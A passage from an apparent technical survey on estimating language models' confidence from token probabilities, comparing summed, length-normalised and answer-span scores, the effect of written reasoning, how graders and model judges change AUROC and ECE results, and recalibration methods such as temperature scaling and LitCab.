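| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, TruthfulQA | 0.578 | 0.614 | 0.556 | 0.399 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.503 | 0.562 | 0.392 | 0.040 |

Summed scores ranked answers better, as measured by AUROC, in eight of the ten cases, while averaged scores had the lower ECE in eight. In the other two ranking comparisons, the models' summed scores were not far above chance. Part of the gap in AUROC may come from different choices, because each method is judged on the options it chose. But averaged scores were poor at separating right from wrong even among their own choices. On ARC, Qwen2.5 7B was wrong on 39.8% of questions when it chose by averages, and discarding the less confident half only reduced the error rate to 36.2%. With sums, the more confident half had an error rate of 14.8%.

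The dilution described above probably explains much of this. The prompt already contains the options, so once the model has written the first word or two of one, the remaining tokens are nearly certain. In a long option, there are many of these tokens, so the few that decided between the options have little effect on the average.

Averaging probably lowers the ECE because it flattens the shares. If all options have $n$ tokens, dividing their log-probabilities by $n$ is the same as temperature scaling with $T = n$. Two six-token options with log-probabilities of −1 and −4 get shares of 0.95 and 0.05 from sums, but 0.62 and 0.38 from averages. This can improve an overconfident model's calibration, but the amount of flattening depends on the options' length, not on any evidence about accuracy. In the extreme case, TinyLlama on TruthfulQA, the averaged score had an ECE of only 0.040, but the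 model was right 26.5% of the time and the score ranked its answers only slightly better than chance.

Free-form answers have no list of options to divide by, and length normalisation raises their confidence scores instead of flattening them. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, used the length-normalised probability of greedy answers to the short questions of AmbigQA. With the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, 42.6% of the answers exactly matched a reference. The calibration error, measured with a version of ECE that smooths over neighbouring confidences instead of using bins, was 0.543, close to the 0.574 that a model with the same accuracy would get by always giving a confidence of 1. If the scores were too high throughout, they averaged about 0.97.

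Exact matching marks some correct rewordings as wrong, which accounts for part of that gap. Nikas and colleagues did not test raw probability, so their result does not show how much of the error came from the division. The model mattered too, since further training on 5,000 similar questions lowered the error of the same score to 0.127. Si and colleagues also found the same kind of score well calibrated for GPT-3 on TriviaQA. But the division can only raise a confidence, so it can't correct the confidence of an instruction-tuned model whose raw probabilities are already too high.

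## Scoring only the words that carry the answer

Raw and length-normalised probability both cover every token in a reply, so the "It is" in "It is Canberra" counts towards the confidence as well as the name. An alternative is to score only the tokens that state the answer. If these stand at positions $a$ to $b$ of the reply $y$, the answer-span probability is

$$p_{\text{span}} = \prod_{t=a}^{b} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

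Computing the score means finding the answer words in the reply, looking up the probability of each of their tokens given all the text before it, and multiplying these probabilities. In "It is Canberra", the only answer word is "Canberra", a single token with probability 0.8 after "It is", so the score is 0.8. The other words add no factors of their own, but those before the answer still affect the probabilities of its tokens.

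| Reply | Raw | Length-normalised, with end | Answer span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Canberra, Australia | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| It is Canberra | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Sydney | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| It is Sydney | 0.025 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The span score separates the two cities far more clearly than the other two scores, and adding ", Australia" no longer lowers it.

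### One opening out of many

"Canberra" scores 0.60 at the start of a reply and 0.80 after "It is", although the model's total probability for Canberra is 0.70 whichever reply it writes. At the start, the name competes with "Sydney" but also with "It", which is only another way to begin. After "It is", the only competitor is Sydney. Averaging over the possible openings recovers the total:

$$0.60 + 0.125 \times 0.8 = 0.70$$

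The first term needs no extra weight, because 0.60 already includes the chance that the reply starts directly with the name.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, give the general formula. With $r$ for whatever text comes before the answer $a$,

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(a \mid x, r)\; p(r \mid x)$$

A span score is $p(a \mid x, r)$, where $r$ is the one text that the model happened to write before the answer. It is close to the answer's total probability across all openings only if the answer would be about equally probable after the other likely ones. The difference is modest when $r$ is a phrase like "It is", but it can be larger when $r$ is a page of reasoning.

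### Finding the answer words

The simplest way to find the span is to have the model reply in a set format. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) has the model write its reasoning, then a set marker, then the answer, and counts everything after the marker as the span. This fails when the model leaves out the marker. The span also still includes filler if the model writes "It is Canberra" after the marker.

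For maths problems, a common rule takes the last number in the reply as the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024) mentions this rule, and one of the replies printed in the paper shows how it can fail: "Kylar needs to pay $64 for 16 glasses." The last number is 16, but the answer is 64.

They also describe a method based on string matching. It appends "So the answer is" to the finished reply, lets the model continue, and searches the original reply for the words the model adds. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses the same procedure. The search finds nothing if the model writes "sixty-four" when the original reply had "64", and it is ambiguous if the answer occurs more than once. In a reply such as "Canberra was founded in 1913, so the capital is Canberra", the model probably assigns a much higher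 probability to the second mention than to the first.

*GCoT-Decoding* (2026) compared a fixed rule with scoring the continuation after "So the answer is" as ways to choose among several replies. Switching from the rule to the continuation lowered results by 5 to 12 points on a set of sports questions. On two sets of maths problems, the switch often removed most of the advantage over greedy decoding.

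A second model can find the answer in replies of any format. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, define the exact answer tokens as those whose modification would change whether the answer is correct, whatever comes after them. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", this is "Hartford". In practice, for open questions, they first searched the reply for the reference answer. If it was missing, they asked an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B to copy out the short answer, up to five times, until the result was an exact substring of the reply. In a separate check on 1,000 TriviaQA replies, four models extracted the answers from their own replies with success rates of 95% to 99%.

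Searching for the reference answer works only in an experiment, since a user who had the reference would not need a confidence score. With this method, Orgad and colleagues mostly located correct answers by string search and wrong ones with a model. If that model tended to copy longer spans, the wrong answers would have more tokens and probably lower scores for that reason alone. The researchers also dropped questions when they could not extract a valid answer, so their results don't cover the replies where span scoring is hardest.

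### Exact answer tokens against whole replies

Orgad and colleagues compared scores over the whole reply with scores over the exact answer tokens, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The models answered freely, with greedy decoding, on ten sets of tasks. The scores were the average, lowest and highest token probabilities and the same three statistics for logits. They did not include the product of the probabilities. The lowest probability usually ranked answers best. The table gives its AUROC over the whole reply and then over the exact answer tokens.

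| Task | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruction-tuned | Llama 3, base | Llama 3, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.82 → 0.85 | 0.59 → 0.74 | 0.79 → 0.82 | 0.67 → 0.79 |
| Who played a film role | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.60 → 0.73 | 0.74 → 0.74 | 0.65 → 0.74 |
| Maths problems | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.50 → 0.75 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.64 → 0.86 |
| Winobias | 0.52 → 0.58 | 0.58 → 0.57 | 0.43 → 0.53 | 0.65 → 0.62 |

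On the first three tasks, the instruction-tuned models gained 0.09 to 0.25, while the base models gained at most 0.03. A likely reason is that instruction-tuned models use more words around their answers, so the least probable token in a reply is often part of the phrasing rather than the answer. The two kinds of model were also given different prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

Winobias asks which of two people in a sentence a pronoun refers to. Span scoring raised the AUROC of both base models on this task, though only to 0.58 and 0.53, and slightly lowered the AUROC of the instruction-tuned models. On Winogrande, a similar task, it lowered the AUROC of the instruction-tuned Mistral from 0.59 to 0.46. In both tasks, the two possible answers are words already in the prompt, and token probabilities did not rank the answers well, whichever tokens were scored.

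The effect also depends on how the token probabilities are combined. For the base Llama on HotpotQA without supporting documents, restricting the score to the answer raised the AUROC of the lowest token probability from 0.62 to 0.76, but lowered that of the average probability from 0.67 to 0.62. Averaging over the answer span still dilutes the effect of one low-probability token in a long name, as length normalisation does.

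Orgad and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the network's internal activations at the last exact answer token. For the instruction-tuned Mistral, these reached 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.92 on Winobias, compared with 0.74 and 0.57 for the lowest span probability. The network therefore contains information about errors that the probabilities of the answer tokens do not show. However, training such a classifier requires graded answers, and the study's classifiers did not carry over between tasks that need different skills.

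### Weighting tokens by their importance

Cutting out a span gives each token a weight of either one or zero. Two earlier methods use intermediate weights, which avoids having to decide where the answer begins and ends. MARS, the method of Bakman and colleagues, replaces the equal exponents of the geometric mean with

$$\prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})^{w_t}, \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{2L} + \frac{u_t}{2}$$

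where $L$ is the number of tokens and the importances $u_t$ add up to 1. To find the importances, they mask one phrase at a time, and a model built for grading answers judges whether the rest still matches the full reply. A phrase is important if the match fails without it. They then trained a small network to predict these importances in one pass.

For "Mars is known as the Red Planet", with a probability of 0.4 for "Mars" and 1 for each of the six words after it, the length-normalised score was 0.88. If all the importance falls on "Mars", its exponent is 1/14 + 1/2 = 0.57 and the score is 0.59. The score is still above 0.4 because half of the total weight is always split equally among all the words in the reply.

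Bakman and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Compared with the length-normalised score, MARS raised AUROC by an average of 4.9 points on TriviaQA, 2.4 on Natural Questions and 1.3 on WebQA. On 415 medical questions, whose answers tend to be several sentences long, AUROC rose only from 62.4 to 62.9.

They also varied how a phrase's weight is divided among its tokens. With Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 75.1 both when the most uncertain token got all the weight and when the tokens shared it equally. It fell to 69.9 when the least uncertain token got all the weight, about the same as without importance weighting (70.2). Their explanation is that "speare" is almost certain once a model has written "Shake", so its probability gives little evidence of whether Shakespeare is the right answer.

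All these gains are relative to length-normalised probability, which other studies found to rank short answers no better than the raw product. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, included both comparisons. They delete each token in turn and measure with a similarity model how much the meaning changes. The resulting relevances $r_t$, scaled to add up to 1, weight the uncertainties of the tokens:

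$$\text{TokenSAR} = \sum_t r_t \cdot \bigl(-\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\bigr)$$

In OPT 13B, an open base model, tokens of little relevance accounted for most of the total uncertainty in answers to questions about a passage. Yet giving such tokens less weight did little more than make up for the loss caused by dividing by length. Over four instruction-tuned models on TriviaQA and the science set SciQ, with five sampled answers per question, the average AUROC was 0.678 with relevance weights, 0.675 for the plain unweighted sum and 0.644 for the per-token average. A version of relevance weighting that also compared the meanings of the five answers reached 0.724.

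One possible reason is that the relevances, like the importances in MARS, add up to 1. If the answer is a name of four equally relevant tokens, each gets a weight of a quarter, and the score is the geometric mean over the name. The weights keep filler from diluting the score, but the answer's own tokens still dilute one another. Taking the product over a span avoids this.

### Choosing among replies by span confidence

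Wang and Zhou used span confidence to choose among several replies to the same question. They gave questions to the base version of PaLM 2 Large without asking for reasoning. Starting from each of the ten most probable first tokens, they continued with greedy decoding, which produced ten replies per question. They then scored the answer span of each reply by the average gap between the most probable token $v_1$ and the runner-up $v_2$:

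$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|\text{answer}|} \sum_{t \in \text{answer}} \bigl[\, p(v_1 \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) - p(v_2 \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \,\bigr]$$

In the Canberra example, the gap is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 at the start of a reply and 0.6 after "It is". Wang and Zhou report that the token's probability alone did slightly worse than the gap.

| How to pick the reply | First 100 GSM8K problems | Was a celebrity born in an even year? |
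|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44% | 57% |
| Highest raw probability of ten | 37% | 55% |
| Highest length-normalised probability of ten | 51% | 57% |
| Largest span gap of ten | 72% | 95% |

Span scoring clearly succeeded on this task, where whole-reply probability did little better than greedy decoding or did worse. But the individual replies suggest that the score was picking up whether the model worked toward its answer or gave it directly. Asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, the model gave the bare answer "Even" with a gap of 0.207, and "1964, an even year" with a gap of 0.949. In the problem about the glasses, the direct answer "60" had a gap of 0.058, and the reply that worked its way to 64 had a gap of 0.994.

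The gap was large when the reply already contained the steps leading to the answer. Of the replies the score selected for the 100 maths problems, 88% contained step-by-step reasoning. The score helped by separating replies with reasoning, which were more often right, from replies without it. It cannot help in this way if every reply contains reasoning, as is now usual for such problems.

### After written reasoning

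Suppose the model reasons before it answers the Canberra question. Its reasoning concludes that the answer is Canberra in 70% of attempts and Sydney in 30%, and the model then names that city with probability 0.99. The span score is 0.99 for both answers, but the total probability of Canberra is still about 0.70, since 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696. The uncertainty is mostly in which reasoning the model writes, and the span score omits that factor, $p(r \mid x)$. If the model is right 70% of the time, a span score that is always 0.99 is 29 percentage points too high on average, and it cannot rank the answers because they all get the same score.

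Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) call this effect implicit answer conditioning in *The Cost of Reasoning*, which tests it on models that answer questions about images. In one example, the model gives a length of 3 inches when the correct value is 2. Its confidence in the wrong answer rises as the reasoning converges on it, and ends up higher than when the model answers directly. They ran the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on four question sets, with and without a request to reason, and computed the probability of the final answer span only. Without reasoning, scores based on the answer tokens were often the best at ranking right answers above wrong ones. With reasoning, these scores ranked answers substantially less well, even where accuracy improved. The decline was larger in a version of the model trained to reason. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average, so length does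 not explain the high confidence.

Li and colleagues also measured calibration for nine instruction-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They used the maths datasets GSM8K and MATH, and BBH, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. They kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a score that is always 1 or always 0 has an ECE of 0.5.

| Score | AUROC, GSM8K | AUROC, MATH | AUROC, BBH | ECE, GSM8K | ECE, MATH | ECE, BBH |
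|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer span | 0.607 | 0.739 | 0.661 | 0.484 | 0.437 | 0.381 |
| Whole reply, raw | 0.667 | 0.790 | 0.636 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.453 |
| Whole reply, average token | 0.611 | 0.690 | 0.593 | 0.419 | 0.415 | 0.426 |
| Attention-based estimate | 0.613 | 0.695 | 0.667 | 0.336 | 0.258 | 0.242 |

The span scores on GSM8K were too high throughout, averaging about 0.98. Raw probability is too low, because the product over hundreds of tokens is practically zero, but it ranked answers better than the span scores on both maths sets. Li and colleagues attribute this to length, since wrong solutions in those sets were longer. On BBH, where lengths were more even, the span scores ranked answers slightly better.

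The last row shows their own attempt to approximate the sum over all reasoning. They use attention weights, which measure how strongly the network draws on each earlier token, to find up to ten reasoning tokens that most influenced the answer. They then sum the joint probability of these tokens and the answer over a few variants, each with one token changed. This lowered the ECE considerably. The estimate ranked answers about as well as the plain span on GSM8K and BBH, but worse on MATH.

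*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* found that whole-reply averages were better calibrated than answer-only scores on maths, and it offers a complementary explanation. Right and wrong solutions differ slightly in probability at many points in the reasoning, and averaging over the whole reply combines these small differences. The final answer tokens show little of this difference because their probabilities are close to 1. The advantage is less certain in some settings, where the confidence intervals of the two kinds of score overlapped.

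The collapse affects some models more than others. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, examined the probability of the final answer letter on fixed-choice questions. After reasoning, gpt-oss (OpenAI) and Magistral (Mistral) put nearly all the probability on one letter. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept it more spread out, and were calibrated about as well as base models or better. Müller and colleagues observed that the reasoning of gpt-oss and Magistral settles on an option early, while that of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compares several options and includes expressions of doubt. They suspect differences in training are the cause but could not test this. The result may not extend beyond lettered options, since a Qwen3 reasoning model and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were among those whose answer-only scores did worse on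 the maths problems.

The effect has also caused problems in studies of other questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) preregistered a plan to compute ECE from token probabilities, then found that an answer named in the reasoning biased the probabilities of the final choice. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) interrupts the reasoning at 95% of its length, asks for the current answer, reads the probabilities of the options, and rescales them with a fitted temperature. By that point the model has done nearly all of its reasoning and committed to an answer, so most of the conditioning on that reasoning remains.

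Putting the answer before the explanation avoids the problem, because the probability of the answer's words then depends only on the question and the prompt. Cole and colleagues found that PaLM's raw probability was far better calibrated when the answer came first. This order suits factual questions that a model can answer without intermediate steps. On problems that need such steps, the model has to give its answer before working through them.

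## How grading and the choice of metric change the verdict

Every ECE and AUROC reported so far compares confidence scores with grades of right or wrong. On a fixed-choice test, a program assigns the grade by comparing letters. With free-form answers, a grader has to decide, for example, whether "It is Canberra" matches the reference answer "Canberra". Graders disagree often enough to change which confidence score looks best.

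### Four ways to grade "It is Canberra"

Exact match compares the model's answer with the reference answer, usually after lowercasing both and removing punctuation. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "It is Canberra" counts as wrong.

Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. Precision $P$ is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$. Here $P$ is 1/3 and $R$ is 1, so F1 is 0.5. The grader then compares F1 with a threshold to decide whether the answer counts as correct.

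ROUGE-L comes from research on summaries. It counts the words in the longest series that appears in both texts in order, with gaps allowed, and combines precision and recall in the same way. For a one-word reference, it gives the same 0.5.

A model judge is a second language model, prompted to judge whether an answer means the same as the reference answer, given the question. The last row below gives the verdicts a competent judge should reach.

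| Grader | It is Canberra | The capital city of Australia is Canberra | It is Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Word-overlap F1, threshold 0.3 | right (0.50) | wrong (0.25) | wrong (0) |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.5 | borderline (0.50) | wrong (0.25) | wrong (0) |
| Model judge | right | right | wrong |

An answer of $n$ words that contains a one-word reference has an F1 of $2/(n+1)$, so it reaches a threshold of 0.5 only if it has at most three words, and 0.3 only if it has at most five. Wrong answers can also score high. If the reference is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney" shares five of its six words and has an F1 of 0.83.

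Using recall alone removes the penalty for length, but it also gives "Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra" full marks when the reference is "Canberra". Scoring software also introduces errors. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found that common implementations of two related measures, ROUGE-2 and BLEU, return zero for texts shorter than two and four words respectively, so the answer "Canberra" scores zero even when it matches the reference exactly.

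### Graders compared with people

Santilli and colleagues tested how much the choice of grader matters. They took four instruction-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters and scored their answers on four question sets, using eight confidence methods and seven graders. The prompt asked for a single brief but complete sentence. For 450 answers from one model, four people each judged whether the answer meant the same as the reference.

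The table gives each grader's agreement with these four people as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. AlignScore is a small model trained to check whether two texts are consistent.

| Grader | Threshold | Kappa with the four people |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 |
| Word-overlap F1 | 0.3 | 0.17–0.21 |
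| ROUGE-L recall | 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 |
| AlignScore | 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 |
| Qwen2.5 72B as judge | – | 0.80–0.85 |
| Another person | – | 0.83–0.86 |

The two model-based graders agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. ROUGE-L F1 with a threshold of 0.5, a common choice in earlier studies, agreed with people no better than chance, presumably because it marked nearly every full-sentence answer wrong. No single lower threshold fixes this. On TriviaQA, a threshold of 0.1 gave a kappa above 0.4 and a threshold of 0.3 gave a kappa below 0.1, while on SimpleQA the 0.3 threshold did better than the 0.1 threshold.

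### Noise and bias in AUROC

A grader that makes mistakes does not necessarily make a comparison of confidence scores unfair. Let $a$ be the share of answers graded right that really are right, and $b$ the share graded wrong that really are wrong. If the grader's mistakes have nothing to do with the confidence score, the formula that Santilli and colleagues derive simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (a+b-1)\,(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

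With $a = b = 0.9$, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74 and one of 0.70 as 0.66. Both move towards 0.5, but the better score still has the higher AUROC as long as $a+b$ exceeds 1. A larger sample then makes the comparison more reliable.

The formula fails when the same property of an answer affects both the score and the grader's mistakes. Suppose there are 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and half of each group is short and half long. A score that depends only on length, and is higher for short answers, has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the grader marks short answers correctly but rejects every long one, it accepts only the 50 short right answers. Of the 150 it rejects, the 100 long answers score lower than the accepted ones and the 50 short answers tie with them. Ties count half, so the measured AUROC is (100 + 25)/150 = 0.83.

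A useful score that ignores length, with a true AUROC of 0.80, would have a measured AUROC of 0.70 with this grader, since $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 2/3. The useless score would still rank higher, and more data would not correct the order. This is what Santilli and colleagues mean by bias as opposed to noise. The argument applies to any property that affects both the confidence score and the grade. Rare words, for instance, can lower a model's confidence and reduce an answer's overlap with the reference.

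### Raw and normalised scores under different graders

Length had this effect in their data. Under most graders based on text overlap or similarity, answer length alone was competitive with real confidence methods, but it ranked last under the two model-based graders. The next table gives rank correlations with length and with the graders' verdicts. Signs are set so that a positive value means higher scores go with longer answers or with answers graded correct.

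| Score | Length | ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.1 | ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | AlignScore | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | −0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Number of tokens | 1.0 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Raw probability looks far better than length-normalised probability under ROUGE-L. Most of that advantage disappears under the model-based graders, and it is unclear from the two rounded figures which score is better. Santilli and colleagues suspect that length also inflated the rank of raw probability in LM-Polygraph, a benchmark from 2023. They list Duan and colleagues among those who graded with a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.5, so the plain sum's lead over the per-token average in that study may come partly from the grader. The effect should be smaller for answers of one or two words, which vary less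 in length.

Some of the evidence for raw probability does not depend on overlap graders. Aichberger and colleagues found that it outperformed the normalised score on full sentences graded by a Llama model. Ielanskyi and colleagues averaged results from several judges, included tasks that a program can check exactly, and found length normalisation harmful in almost every setting. Three of these four researchers had also proposed the greedy raw score, so a replication by others would be useful. Raw probability has ranked answers at least as well as the normalised score in most tests so far, but a large lead measured with word overlap deserves little trust.

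Overlap graders do not always favour the raw score. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), the AUROC of length-normalised probability for a Mistral model on NQ-Open fell from 0.852 to 0.584 when a model judge replaced ROUGE-L. For a Llama model on the same questions, it hardly changed (0.709 to 0.700). Length also remained informative under the judge, unlike in the data of Santilli and colleagues. With example answers in the prompt, the length of Mistral's answer had an average AUROC of 0.693 over three question sets, compared with 0.635 for normalised probability. Wrong answers there tended to be longer, so length carries some real information about correctness.

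Researchers can make a method look better by choosing a grader that favours it. Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each of 14 methods ranked in the top three across their question-answering tests. The greedy raw score ranked in the top three in 38% of cases when they averaged over judges, and in 69% when they picked the grader that favoured it most. For length-normalised probability, the figures were 13% and 44%.

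### Weaknesses of model judges

A judge given only the reference answer repeats the reference's mistakes. Santilli and colleagues told their human raters to ignore their own knowledge and compare the answer with the reference, so a judge can agree closely with them and still repeat those mistakes. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), people instead looked up the facts for 400 answers that five systems gave to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. About 30% of the answers that the dataset's reference-based labels marked wrong were right.

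On these answers, exact match had an average error of 0.82 on right answers and 0.01 on wrong ones. A yes-or-no model judge given the references had errors of 0.20 and 0.03. Feng and colleagues built a grader that also retrieves evidence from Wikipedia when an answer does not match the references. It cut the error on right answers to 0.08 but raised the error on wrong answers to 0.07.

The direction of a judge's errors varies with the task. Measured against human grading, the judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which covers legal questions, wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers, often because it found a correct answer too vague, and wrongly accepted only 0.9%. The judge in *BLUEX v2* (2026), on Brazilian entrance exams, was mostly too lenient. Simple answers are easier to judge. On maths problems with whole-number answers, the judge in *KCSAT-ML* (2026) agreed with a rule-based grader on 99.3%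 of the answers that the rule-based grader could parse.

Verdicts also depend on the judge's prompt and model. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of prompt, reasoning effort and model on 600 answers, with the verified answer supplied. All 60 agreed on 429 answers, and agreement was below 90% on 47. Small differences in AUROC can therefore be meaningless when they rest on a single judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the choice of judge produced a standard deviation of up to 0.04, about as large as many gaps between methods. Averaging over four judges roughly halved that deviation, and using more than about ten judges added little.

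Some current benchmarks grade answers by majority vote, as *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) does with judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A vote cannot correct a mistake that all the judges share, such as rejecting a synonym missing from the reference list. The benchmark's developers noticed such gaps because many models kept giving the same unlisted answer. If one model both produces the confidence score and grades the answers, its blind spots can affect both. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any judge against human graders before using it on a new task.

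### Correcting the size of a score

Suppose the grading is sound and a score still turns out too high. If the error follows a fixed pattern, a rising curve from score to accuracy, fitted on graded answers, can remove it. For a single score $p$, temperature scaling uses

$$q = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

and needs only one fitted number, $T$. Platt scaling, the S-shaped curve that Xia and colleagues used, needs two, $a$ and $b$. Isotonic fitting assumes no formula. It finds the set of rising or level steps that fits the graded answers best, and merges neighbouring groups whose accuracies are in the wrong order.

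The invented example below has 200 answers, half of them right. The third column gives the accuracy at each score, and the last three give the rescaled confidences.

| Score | Answers | Accuracy | Temperature, $T$ = 2 | Platt, $a$ = 8, $b$ = −6.3 | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

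The ECE is 0.29 for the original scores, 0.17 after temperature scaling, 0.02 after Platt scaling and zero after isotonic fitting. Temperature scaling reduces it least because it can only pull a score towards 0.5, never past it, so 0.60 cannot become 0.20. The zero is partly due to testing the isotonic fit on the same answers used to fit it.

The AUROC is 0.725 in all four cases. A strictly rising curve leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so it cannot help separate right answers from wrong ones. Isotonic fitting can make two different scores equal, which may shift the AUROC slightly, but it never moves a lower-scored answer above a higher-scored one.

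Applying a temperature to every token's logits is an exception, because its effect depends on the competing tokens. If one answer is a single token with probability 0.60 and its only rival has 0.40, a temperature of 0.5 raises the answer's probability to 0.69. If another answer is a single token with probability 0.55 and the remaining 0.45 is spread evenly over 100 tokens, the same temperature raises its probability to 0.99, so it now ranks above the first.

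A fitted curve also depends on the questions used to fit it. If the three groups in the example were right only 10%, 30% and 50% of the time on a harder set, the isotonic confidences would have an ECE of 0.20 on that set. Jiang and colleagues found different best temperatures for their training and test questions. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for Llama 2 7B on each task's training questions, which lowered the ECE from 0.112 to 0.079 on TriviaQA but raised it from 0.138 to 0.161 on TruthfulQA.

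The fitted curve also reproduces the grader's errors. In a pilot test by Feng and colleagues, exact match rejected 48 of 115 right answers, or 42%. If exact match rejected the same share at every level of confidence, answers with a perfectly calibrated score of 0.80 would be marked right only 46% of the time, and the curve would lower their score to 0.46.

The pilot, which used confidences that the models stated in words, had a similar result. Feng and colleagues used exact match to fit the curves and to choose among them, a constant and the unchanged confidence. On 141 other answers, the chosen rules improved the Brier score by 0.239 under exact-match grading but worsened it by 0.103 under human grading. On a new set of questions, they worsened it by only 0.017 under human grading, too small a change to distinguish from zero.

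### LitCab changes the order

Improving the ranking takes information beyond the score itself. LitCab, the method of Liu and colleagues, takes it from the network's last layer of internal activations. At each position $t$ of an answer, this layer holds a list of numbers $h_t$ that reflects the text so far. LitCab adds a correction to the logits $z_t$,

$$z'_t = z_t + W h_t + b$$

and recomputes the token probabilities with the softmax. The confidence $\hat p$ is the length-normalised probability computed from these new values. Only $W$ and $b$ are trained, and they add less than 2% to the model's parameters. Because the correction depends on the question and the answer, two answers with the same original score can end up with different confidences.

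For short answers, the training data consist of reference answers $y$ and three wrong answers $y'$ per question, sampled from the model. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_{y'} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 + \hat p(y' \mid x) - \hat p(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

Both confidences lie between 0 and 1, so a term of the loss reaches zero only when the right answer has confidence 1 and the wrong answer has confidence 0. The loss therefore keeps widening the gap between them, unlike the margin loss of Jiang and colleagues, which stops once the gap is large enough.

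Liu and colleagues tested LitCab on Llama 2 7B and used GPT-4 to grade the answers. In the table, "top half" is the accuracy of the more confident half of the answers. Coverage is the largest share of answers, counted from the most confident down, whose accuracy still meets the target in the first column.

| Questions and target | ECE, original | ECE, temperature | ECE, LitCab | Top half, original → LitCab | Coverage, original → LitCab |
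|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 50% | 0.171 | 0.165 | 0.101 | 28.8% → 30.0% | 11.5% → 10.5% |
| SciQ, 90% | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 76.4% → 76.2% | 21.1% → 22.1% |
| TriviaQA, 60% | 0.112 | 0.079 | 0.081 | 50.0% → 47.8% | 11.1% → 20.1% |
| TruthfulQA, 40% | 0.138 | 0.161 | 0.105 | 31.4% → 31.4% | 13.6% → 19.5% |
| WikiQA, 50% | 0.075 | 0.066 | 0.075 | 38.8% → 39.7% | 1.2% → 6.2% |

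LitCab clearly improved calibration on Natural Questions and TruthfulQA. On TriviaQA, temperature scaling did as well with a single fitted number. The gains in ranking are less certain. Coverage rose in four of five cases, but accuracy on the most confident half of answers hardly changed, and it fell on TriviaQA. Temperature scaling changed neither measure in any case.

LitCab needs right and wrong answers for training on each task. Measuring agreement among ten sampled answers needs no such training, but it requires generating the extra samples. The half of answers that agreement ranked most confident was more accurate than LitCab's top half on Natural Questions (34.0%), TruthfulQA (40.5%) and WikiQA (62.8%), and less accurate on the other two sets.

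### Answering only above a threshold

In selective answering, a system answers only if its confidence clears a threshold, and otherwise declines or passes the question to a person. In the invented example, answering everything gives an accuracy of 50%. A threshold of 0.80 on the original score gives 60% accuracy at 75% coverage, and a threshold of 0.95 gives 80% accuracy at 25% coverage. Rescaling the scores changes the thresholds but not these pairs of accuracy and coverage, because the answers stay in the same order. Answering more questions at the same accuracy requires a better ranking.

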